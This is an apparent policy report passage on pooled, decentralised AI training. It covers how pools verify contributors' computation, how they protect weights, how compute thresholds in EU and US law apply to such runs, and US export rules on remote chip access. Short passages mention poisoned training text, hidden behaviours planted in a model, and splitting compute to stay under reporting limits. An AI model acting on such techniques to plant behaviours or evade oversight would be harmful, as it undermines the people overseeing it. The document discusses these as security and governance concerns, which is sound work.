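A pool can check whether participants ran the right computation instead of judging the result. A cryptographic proof would be the most reliable evidence, but producing one takes far too many computing resources. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a proof requires at least 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself, and reports that proving one training step of a 125-million-parameter model takes about 15 minutes. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) gives a wider range of 100 to 10,000 times.

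Repeating a random sample of the work takes much less computing than repeating all of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which a trainer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used, and a checker later repeats some segments of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same idea to checking what states declare about their training runs.

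If a checker repeats a share p of the steps and k of them are false, the chance of missing every false step is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a pool checks 1 per cent of steps at random, a participant who fakes 500 steps escapes detection 0.7 per cent of the time, but one who tampers with a single step escapes 99 per cent of the time. Random checks therefore catch participants who fake many steps to avoid work, but usually miss a rare, deliberate intervention. Arun and colleagues also report that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning.

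*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes tampering harder to hide. It records a fingerprint of the weights after every step, in a chain that the trainer can't rewrite without being detected, and it also repeats randomly chosen steps. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long. Liu and Sharma designed the system for a single trainer, though, and their practical version depends on disguised software that runs on the trainer's own machine but that the trainer must be unable to forge.

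**Verde**, from the start-up Gensyn, gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee settles the dispute:

1. Both providers send fingerprints of their saved weights, and the referee finds the interval in which they first disagree.
2. They repeat that interval and save more often, until the referee has found the exact training step.
3. They send fingerprints of every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first one with different results.
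4. The referee repeats only that operation and rejects the provider who got it wrong.

The referee needs little computing power, and the result is correct if at least one provider is honest. For this to work, two honest providers must get exactly the same numbers, but different processors often give slightly different ones. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Verde forces every machine to calculate in the same order, which added about 60 per cent to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter model on one type of chip.

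With two providers, training takes about 3.2 times as much computation as usual, so a pool would lose more than two-thirds of its capacity. A cryptographic proof would require far more computation, but the overhead is still large for pools that are already short of hardware. Verde also guarantees only that providers followed instructions. If the training text contains poisoned examples, honest providers will still train the model on them and damage it.

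**TOPLOC**, a method from Prime Intellect, checks machines that run a model rather than train it (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Once every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the text because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of token by token.

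In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Ong and colleagues caution that slight fine-tuning or minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. TOPLOC alone also can't detect whether a cheaper model generated the text.

INTELLECT-2's contributors only generated attempts at problems, and the project used TOPLOC and several other checks on their work. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the software looked for statistical signs that a smaller model had written an answer, rejected answers that ended suspiciously early, and assigned problems by a fixed formula so that contributors couldn't pick the easy ones. Producing TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1 per cent. Only trusted machines computed the training updates, so the project avoided the harder problem of checking updates from contributors.

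### Keeping members from taking the weights

Covenant-72B's organisers planned to publish its weights, so they didn't need to keep them secret, but Pluralis's plan for shared ownership depends on secrecy. Giving each contributor only one stage of the model isn't enough to protect the weights, because someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes to keep changing the weights so that stages collected at different times don't fit together. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 5, and two participants hold one weight each. They agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides by 2, so they now hold 6 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies its input by 15. They then delete the random number. Later they do the same with 4 and hold 24 and 0.625, which also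 multiply to 15. Someone who combined the 6 from the earlier period with the 0.625 from the later one would have a useless model that multiplies its input by 3.75 instead of 15.

With real models, the method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers. Making 10,000 such changes to two existing models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, raised their perplexity by less than 0.01 at full precision. In training tests with three small models, the method made no meaningful difference to the final loss and added 1.6 per cent to the training time.

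The researchers also tried to repair a 1-billion-parameter model assembled from mismatched pieces. Its perplexity started above 60,000, no better than an untrained model's. Reducing that to 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to reach the same level from scratch. For a large model, theft would therefore be about as expensive as training, at least with the repair method they tried.

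These results on small models are promising, but they come from simulations on a single machine. The researchers didn't test attacks that exploit timing or other traces of a computation. Their training tests also used Muon, an algorithm compatible with the random changes, whereas Pluralis-8B used AdamW.

The method can't help if one party holds every stage at the same moment, because stages from the same moment fit together. An operator therefore has to recognise people who use several identities and limit how many stages each participant can serve. Keeping contributors out of the first and last stages, as Pluralis did with Pluralis-8B, is a simple and effective barrier. But new contributors downloaded their stage from copies that Pluralis kept in cloud storage, so anyone who broke into that storage could have bypassed the barrier. The paper on unextractable models also warns that such models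 would be harder to inspect or disable.

### Private data and compromised machines

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B learned mostly from public web text, so there was little private data to protect. A group of hospitals training a model on their records would have more to protect. With low-communication training, each hospital could keep its records on its own computers, but its updates would still contain information about them, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates. In a split model, the machines in the first stage receive the text itself, and those in the last stage compare the model's predictions with the real text, so trusted parties should run both stages.

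A hardware enclave offers wider protection. It is a part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and shuts out even the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running, which other members can check before they send it any weights or data. Prototypes have run neural networks in enclaves, according to *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, but training a large model across many enclaves is a bigger task. Consumer graphics cards generally lack enclaves, so requiring them would exclude many of the people Pluralis wants to attract.

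Enclaves can also leak data. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying AI training, cites a 2025 attack called CipherSteal that recovers a protected network's input data from patterns in its encrypted memory. Such attacks are a particular worry for pools because the owner has the machine at home and can study it undisturbed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses stronger, tamper-proof enclosures with a separate processor that records training activity, but says they still need research and development.

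Software checks are available now. When Pluralis's Authorizer inspects a new node, it also tries to verify that its program is unmodified, according to Avraham and colleagues. Without protected hardware, though, a skilled owner may be able to fake the result, so the check is more useful against casual tampering than against a determined attacker.

Members also need protection from the pool. INTELLECT-2's contributors used an isolated environment to run code that the model had written. Jaghouar and colleagues consider this enough for simple programming exercises but say that harder tasks would need stronger isolation. The project's relay servers also kept contributors from learning one another's internet addresses, which they could have used to attack each other.

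The organiser's machines are the most dangerous ones for an intruder to control. Most of these defences depend on an honest majority, which could suddenly disappear if an intruder altered the training program that everyone installs. Gauntlet allows several validators to score participants, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only the validator with the most money at stake supplied the list of selected updates and the saved copies of the model.

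### Compared with one company's data centre

A company that trains in its own data centre avoids many of these problems. It doesn't have to check whether a processor did its share of the work, and it can keep the weights on its own machines. It can control who enters the building, restrict and log access to the weights, and dismiss or sue an employee who steals them. Training across several sites weakens these protections only a little, because the company can encrypt the traffic and controls both ends of every link.

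The company still has to worry about its own staff, intruders and suppliers, and one successful break-in can expose the entire model. A member of a well-designed split pool could take only a fraction of the model. Poisoned text threatens companies and pools alike, since both collect much of their training data from the public web.

The data centre is clearly the safer choice today for a model whose weights must stay secret, because the evidence for unextractable models is too limited to rely on when the model is dangerous. If a pool's organisers intend to publish the weights anyway, secrecy matters much less than whether someone has planted a hidden behaviour. The company has an advantage in guarding against that because it knows who has worked on the model, whereas a permissionless pool may have only an account name.

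A pool can better protect a model from its own members by giving sensitive jobs to trusted machines, as the pools that trained INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B did. Those machines need much the same protection as a company's data centre, and a small start-up has to pay for it.

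## Do legal compute thresholds still apply when a run has many hosts?

A legal compute threshold can apply to a pooled training run even if no authority has noticed the run. Finding it would depend on cloud providers, chip records and inspections, but the legal text determines whether the law covers it. The thresholds in the EU, California and New York all count the operations used to train a model, regardless of where the machines are or who owns them. It is less clear who is legally responsible for the total.

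### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

One of the EU's two compute thresholds is 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

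The lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It is a rule of thumb for whether a model counts as "general-purpose". That status brings lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even above 10²³ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose below that figure. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

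The American thresholds are higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. New York's RAISE Act has used the same definition since the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and an Illinois law with similar requirements also starts in 2027.

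In California and New York, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Neither state's definition mentions where the hardware is, how it is networked or who owns it.

### Adding up a pool's operations

The Commission also explains how to count. Providers can use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent, and the guidelines describe two. One starts from the hardware:

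C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of processors, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the average share of that speed they achieve. If the number of processors changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the processors are of different types, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. Suppose a pool has 100 H100s for ten days and 200 for the next ten, all working at 40 per cent of peak speed:

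- **First ten days:** 100 × 864,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP
- **Next ten days:** 200 × 864,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10²² FLOP
- **Total:** about 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP

Neither period alone reaches the EU's lower figure, but together they pass it.

The other method is the 6ND formula, which requires no information about the machines. An organiser who has chosen the size of the model and the amount of training text can calculate the total number of operations before the first node joins. If fewer nodes join than expected, the run takes longer but needs the same number of operations. Calculating the total early matters because the Commission expects providers to estimate it before pre-training begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

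The guidelines make it hard to argue that a large pooled run is really many small ones because each node trains its own copy of the model. If a provider creates a model by averaging weights, the total for the 10²⁵ threshold includes the computing power used to produce all of those weights. The Commission may have been thinking of people who merge finished models, but the wording also fits DiLoCo and its successors, whose nodes in effect average their copies after every round.

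The EU's two figures require different counts. For 10²³ FLOP, the provider counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. For 10²⁵ FLOP, it must also count other work that improves the model, such as generating training examples, including those it later discards. INTELLECT-2's contributors generated such examples, and counting their work would bring the total for that stage of training to about 5.5 times the central cluster's share. The provider could leave out the work of generating the examples if the project made them publicly accessible.

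The guidelines don't explain how to treat updates that a validator rejects. Covenant-72B's validator used about seven in ten of the updates it received. Even if the usual estimate for that model leaves out all the rejected work, adding it would raise the total by 44 per cent, which would not take the model past another threshold.

### The American order that defined a cluster

An earlier American rule did depend on location. President Biden's order on AI, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required reports about large models and also about large computing clusters. Its interim test for a model was the familiar 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. For a cluster, the order set three conditions:

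- The machines were in a single data centre.
- They were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.
- Their combined peak speed was at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

A pool spread over many places would not have counted as a cluster under this definition, whatever its combined computing speed. Covenant-72B's participants also had connections far slower than the definition required. A company training across several giant data centres would have had to report each one that met the conditions, but not the network as a whole.

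The model test had no such gap, because a pooled model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have been reportable even if no cluster was. A pool could already exceed the lower biological threshold, since Covenant-72B was trained with almost five times that amount of computing.

Pistillo and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The order is still a useful example of how one phrase about location can exclude pools from a cluster threshold while a training threshold in the same document covers them.

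### Where the existing pooled models stand

INTELLECT-1's pre-training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. For the two later models, the 6ND formula gives these totals:

- **Pluralis-8B:** 6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 500 billion tokens ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP
- **Covenant-72B:** 6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

As a percentage of each threshold:

| Threshold | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
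|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10²³) | 26% | 60% | 480% |
| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | 0.26% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| California and New York (10²⁶) | 0.026% | 0.06% | 0.48% |

Covenant-72B is therefore very probably a general-purpose model under the EU's guidelines. Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 are probably not, although the Commission could decide that either was versatile enough to qualify. The thresholds for the most advanced models also apply to pools, but all three models are small enough to fall far below them.

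Pooled runs could pass these thresholds fairly soon. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in them grew 20-fold a year up to 2025. If that pace continued, a pooled run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10²⁶ about nine months after that. At fivefold annual growth, which is closer to the pace of the largest companies, a run would pass 10²⁵ almost two years after Covenant-72B and 10²⁶ more than three years after it.

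A pool could become subject to the heaviest EU duties with less computing power if it continues training someone else's model. The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified one does too. For an original trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the computing power used to train Covenant-72B. The same threshold applies if the pool can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took.

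### Exemptions for open models

Many pools publish their weights, and the EU relaxes its rules for open models. A provider that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

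To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider can't charge for access. Covenant-72B probably meets these conditions because it has an open licence. Covenant AI's participants received cryptocurrency, but that shouldn't matter because the Commission's test for monetisation covers what users give in exchange for the model. A model under Pluralis's ownership plan would not qualify, because the weights would remain secret and users would pay.

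The exemption ends once a model poses a systemic risk. A pool that passed 10²⁵ FLOP would have to meet every obligation, and some would be awkward to fulfil. For example, it would have to secure the model's "physical infrastructure", much of which might be in strangers' homes.

California and New York have no exemption for open models. New York exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research body defined in state law, and its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. A university's participation in a pool wouldn't automatically exempt the other members.

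Both states require a developer to publish a short report no later than the day it "deploys" a frontier model. Deploying includes letting outsiders use or copy the model, so publishing the weights counts. But giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying. A pool's members could therefore exchange weights during training without deploying the model.

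### Who the developer of a pooled model is

At least four parties could be responsible for a pooled model: the people who wrote the training code, the company that coordinates the run, the pool's token holders, and the contributors who supply the machines.

**The coordinating company** is the party most likely to be legally responsible everywhere. Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or body, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. When different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it may sometimes be the consortium itself. Covenant AI fits this description well because it chose the training text, set the recipe and released Covenant-72B. So does Pluralis for its own models.

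California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. The word "initiated" fits a coordinator that starts a run on other people's hardware. The definition doesn't require the developer to own the hardware, which makes sense because even the largest developers rent much of theirs.

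**Contributors** are much less likely to count individually. Each trains part of the model but supplies only part of the computing power. If 17 equal contributors completed a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, each would have supplied about 7 × 10²⁴, far below the American threshold. In the EU, a contributor normally doesn't put its own name on the finished model, though that could change if it published the model first. Every participant in Covenant-72B had a complete copy, and the guidelines don't cover a member who releases a joint model without the coordinator.

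**People who write training code** aren't developers merely because others use their method. Google DeepMind invented DiLoCo, but it didn't start the runs that others based on it. However, someone who both writes and launches a training program would have initiated the training, even if the program then ran without any central control. The definition doesn't require a developer to remain in charge afterwards.

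**Token holders** have the weakest connection to a training run. Owning TAO doesn't make someone a developer, just as owning a currency doesn't make them responsible for what others buy with it. Holders who jointly voted to start and finance a particular run would be harder to rule out as developers.

The New York State Senate's bill goes furthest in anticipating a pool with no company behind it. Under the bill, a "person" can be a joint venture, a syndicate, an association or any "group of persons acting in concert". Such a group could be the developer, and all its members' computing power would then count toward the threshold. A court would have to decide whether strangers who run the same software for pay are "acting in concert". Even if they are, the bill doesn't explain which of them must file the reports. SB 53 also uses "person", but its list of terms doesn't define it.

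The New York law also applies to any frontier model developed "in whole or in part" in the state. Under a literal reading, one contributor with a machine in Brooklyn could bring a worldwide run within the law's scope. Spreading a run over many places may therefore expose it to more laws.

Teutonic, the contest in which miners separately try to improve the current best model, is harder to classify. If the miners are working on the organisers' behalf, the Commission would treat each winning round as another stage in a single model's lifecycle and add up the computing power. If they are independent, each is modifying somebody else's model, and the one-third rule applies to each miner separately. It would then be unclear who had to keep a running total. The losing entries probably don't count in either case, since they contribute nothing to the model.

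### Does pooling defeat the purpose of a threshold?

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks training thresholds will not last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, he first argues that a fixed threshold gradually catches small companies because computing power keeps getting cheaper. But if lawmakers raise the threshold, they miss models that achieve the same abilities with less computation. He notes that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key tests 18 months after its release. Training totals are even less informative for models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

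Ball adds that developers could divide a run among many facilities, which would make its full size harder for a government to see. Ball also acknowledges what was unknown at the time, including whether training could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Small pools have since trained across data centres with different owners, and Google's experiments with two generations of its chips suggest that mixing kinds of chips is feasible too.

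This last argument is mainly about detection. Most of Ball's example concerns customer checks at individual data centres, which use access thresholds. If a hundred facilities split 10²⁶ operations equally, each performs 10²⁴, but training the model still takes 10²⁶. A training threshold therefore still applies to a pooled run, but it is harder to enforce. Ball's dilemma about cheaper and more efficient training is a more serious objection, but it applies equally to a single company training in a single building.

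Pistillo and colleagues accept much of this criticism and defend a more modest role for thresholds. Like Heim's own defence of thresholds, theirs treats the training total as a first filter, with evaluations to follow. They list several properties that make computing power suitable for this purpose:

| Property | In a pooled run |
|---|---|
| It is related to a model's abilities | Still true, but large pools need more FLOP for the same ability |
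| Training can't happen without it | Unchanged |
| It is objective and measurable | Unchanged |
| Developers can estimate it in advance | Unchanged if someone plans the run |
| Outsiders can verify it afterwards | Harder, because no single provider has all the records |
| It shows how many resources a developer has | Often false |

Most of these properties still hold when computing power is pooled, at least when the pool has an organiser. Evaluations can't easily replace the threshold because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, developers can reliably test a model's abilities only after training it. By then, dozens of people in a pool like Covenant-72B's have the weights. A rule that applies before training is therefore more useful for such a pool than for a company that can withhold a worrying model.

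Training compute is a weaker guide to ability for pooled models, so a threshold can overstate how capable they are. Suppose a pool of 10,000 nodes uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With Epoch AI's estimated sixfold penalty, its model would be about as capable as one that a data centre trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would apply to the pool's model but not to the data centre's. Time that processors spend waiting for slow connections doesn't add to this problem, because only operations count toward the threshold.

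In smaller pools, the effect may be hard to notice. By the same formula, the conventional model K2 took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B, and the two performed about equally well. Training is also becoming more efficient. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. At that rate, about two years of progress would cancel a sixfold penalty, so a threshold that is too strict for a large pool today could soon be too lenient.

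The EU has two ways to correct such errors. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can submit test results to argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. The provider must make the case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. A pool just above the threshold would have a good argument, since training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing power. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. California and New York provide neither option for individual models.

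Pistillo and colleagues argue that a high compute threshold spares small companies, because only a wealthy developer can afford the computing power to reach it. In a pool, however, contributors can bear most of that cost, so a small start-up could organise a very large run. California and New York reserve their most demanding duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Independent contributors don't control one another, so they aren't affiliates, and their revenue wouldn't count towards the organiser's.

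A start-up whose pool passed 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a basic report, disclose serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so the duties created by the American thresholds would be hard to enforce against the start-up. The EU, by contrast, can fine any provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

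The California Legislature seems to have foreseen part of this. In SB 53's findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered.

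## Can cloud providers and export controls add up capacity across sites?

To enforce a training threshold, an authority needs to know the total computation used in a run. An honest organiser can report it. Otherwise, the authority would depend heavily on the companies that rent out processors, and each normally sees only its own machines. Since November 2026, one American export rule has required a count across several sites, but only for customers with ties to China or other listed countries.

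### What a cloud provider knows

A cloud provider is well placed to monitor training runs because it deals with the customer before and during each run. It knows who signed the contract and who pays. It also knows how many processors the customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. For example, a thousand H100s running for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10²⁴ at 40 per cent of peak speed. The provider can also cut off access at any time, whereas a company that has sold a chip can't easily get it back.

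The provider knows much less about the work itself. Customers have good commercial reasons to keep their code, data and weights private, and the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The customer may also be a reseller or be working for someone else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to identify both the contractual customer and whoever ultimately benefits.

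Cloud providers don't see what their customers do elsewhere. If a cloud company had hosted one of Covenant-72B's participants for the whole run, it would have seen a customer using eight processors to perform roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventeenth of the training. It could not have inferred from the size of that rental that the model had 72 billion parameters. If a participant kept its own server in its office, no cloud provider would have seen that participant's share of the training.

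### Compute structuring and the proposed remedies

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits up a larger sum to avoid the report commits an offence called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. Compute structuring similarly means dividing a workload among providers so that each part stays below a reporting limit. An open pool can look much the same to each provider even if nobody is trying to avoid a limit, because its members rent machines from different companies.

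The best-known remedy also comes from banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They consider this more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a government can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access later.

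Know-your-customer checks identify the customer, but someone still has to compare records across providers. Providers could do this themselves. US law protects banks that share information with one another about suspected money laundering, and cloud companies would probably want similar protection because they compete with one another and their customer lists are valuable.

Alternatively, providers could report to a central authority. In a 2025 paper on detecting compute structuring, Seferis and Fist propose reports on workloads as well as customers. The authority could then look for pieces of the same run at different providers without needing to see the training text or the weights.

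Pooled training is hard to detect through reporting because each participant can be small. An authority would have needed reports on customers with only eight chips to notice one of Covenant-72B's participants. The world's stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, could be divided into 2.5 million groups of that size, and nearly all of them would be doing unrelated work. Reporting works much better when a run is split among a few large clusters, because each cluster is unusual on its own.

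The US Commerce Department proposed its own customer-identification rule in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The American companies would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021. Customer checks have since entered American law through export controls.

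### From shipping chips to renting them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. But these companies could apparently still legally rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, and that new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

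The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

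Its central provision is an access threshold. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A company also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true.

Chip sellers therefore have to find out about their customers' customers. They must obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

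The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs permission for it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies that run data centres abroad are also covered.

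Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open which factors BIS will consider and what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence when the 90 days end. The main exception covers computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content to users, and companies that rely on it must report the arrangement.

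### Why the limit is about 750 H100s

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

At 16 bits, an H100 performs up to about 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can give restricted companies access to 757 H100s without reaching the limit, and the 758th would exceed it.

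Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates the following figures, apart from the number of servers for the last three chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

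This limit is low compared with earlier American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, while 758 H100s need only about one megawatt, including cooling.

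The limit is also low compared with the training thresholds. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 100 days, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the total used to train Covenant-72B, but only a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The TPP limit can't be converted directly into a training total, because it doesn't take into account how long the rental lasts.

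### Counting across two sites

The 12 million units can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes part of the definition, which covers data centres whose facilities are networked "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital as well as physical. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the linked sites as operating as a single pooled resource.

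Commercial products already fit this description. A system that the company WhiteFibre launched in October 2026 joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Suppose a company runs a similar pair of sites outside the United States and rents H100s at both to the same Chinese developer:

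- **First site:** 500 H100s × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP
- **Second site:** 300 H100s × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP
- **Both sites:** 12,665,600 TPP

Neither site reaches the limit alone, but together they exceed it, so the operator needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts only the access that restricted companies receive. Another 10,000 H100s at each site for European customers would not change the result.

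It is less clear whether capacity is added together when the two sites serve different Chinese companies. WilmerHale refers to access for "companies", which suggests that it is, while a second article from National Law Review (2026) describes access for "a company". Morrison Foerster calls the method of adding up capacity one of the key issues that businesses should consider raising in comments to BIS.

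An older control works with shares instead of totals. It has required a licence since November 2023 for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says that this always included cases where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. The two tests can give opposite results:

| Data centre | Used by a Chinese company | Over 50 per cent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
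|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 | No | Yes (15.8 million) |

Under BIS's reading, some existing arrangements have been illegal for years, and BIS advises the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such statements about past projects "contestable". In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had stressed that the 2023 requirement applies to exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

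### Who counts as a restricted user

Law firms describe the restricted companies differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes them as companies headquartered in a listed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies located in a listed country and companies owned or controlled by people or organisations there. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

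Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the licence requirement with the customer check. According to National Law Review, the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer check is broader and covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country.

For example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company is clearly restricted. A Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese minority investor has neither its headquarters nor a parent in China, so on National Law Review's account it wouldn't trigger the licence requirement by itself, though the data centre would still have to find out about the investor. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership, which could make the start-up restricted. A careful data centre will probably treat such a customer as restricted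 until BIS clarifies this.

The rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through somebody else. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that this includes cases where an unrestricted customer trains models for such a company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. This matters for pools, where many parties take part in training a model that others will use.

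### Could a pool of small owners be covered?

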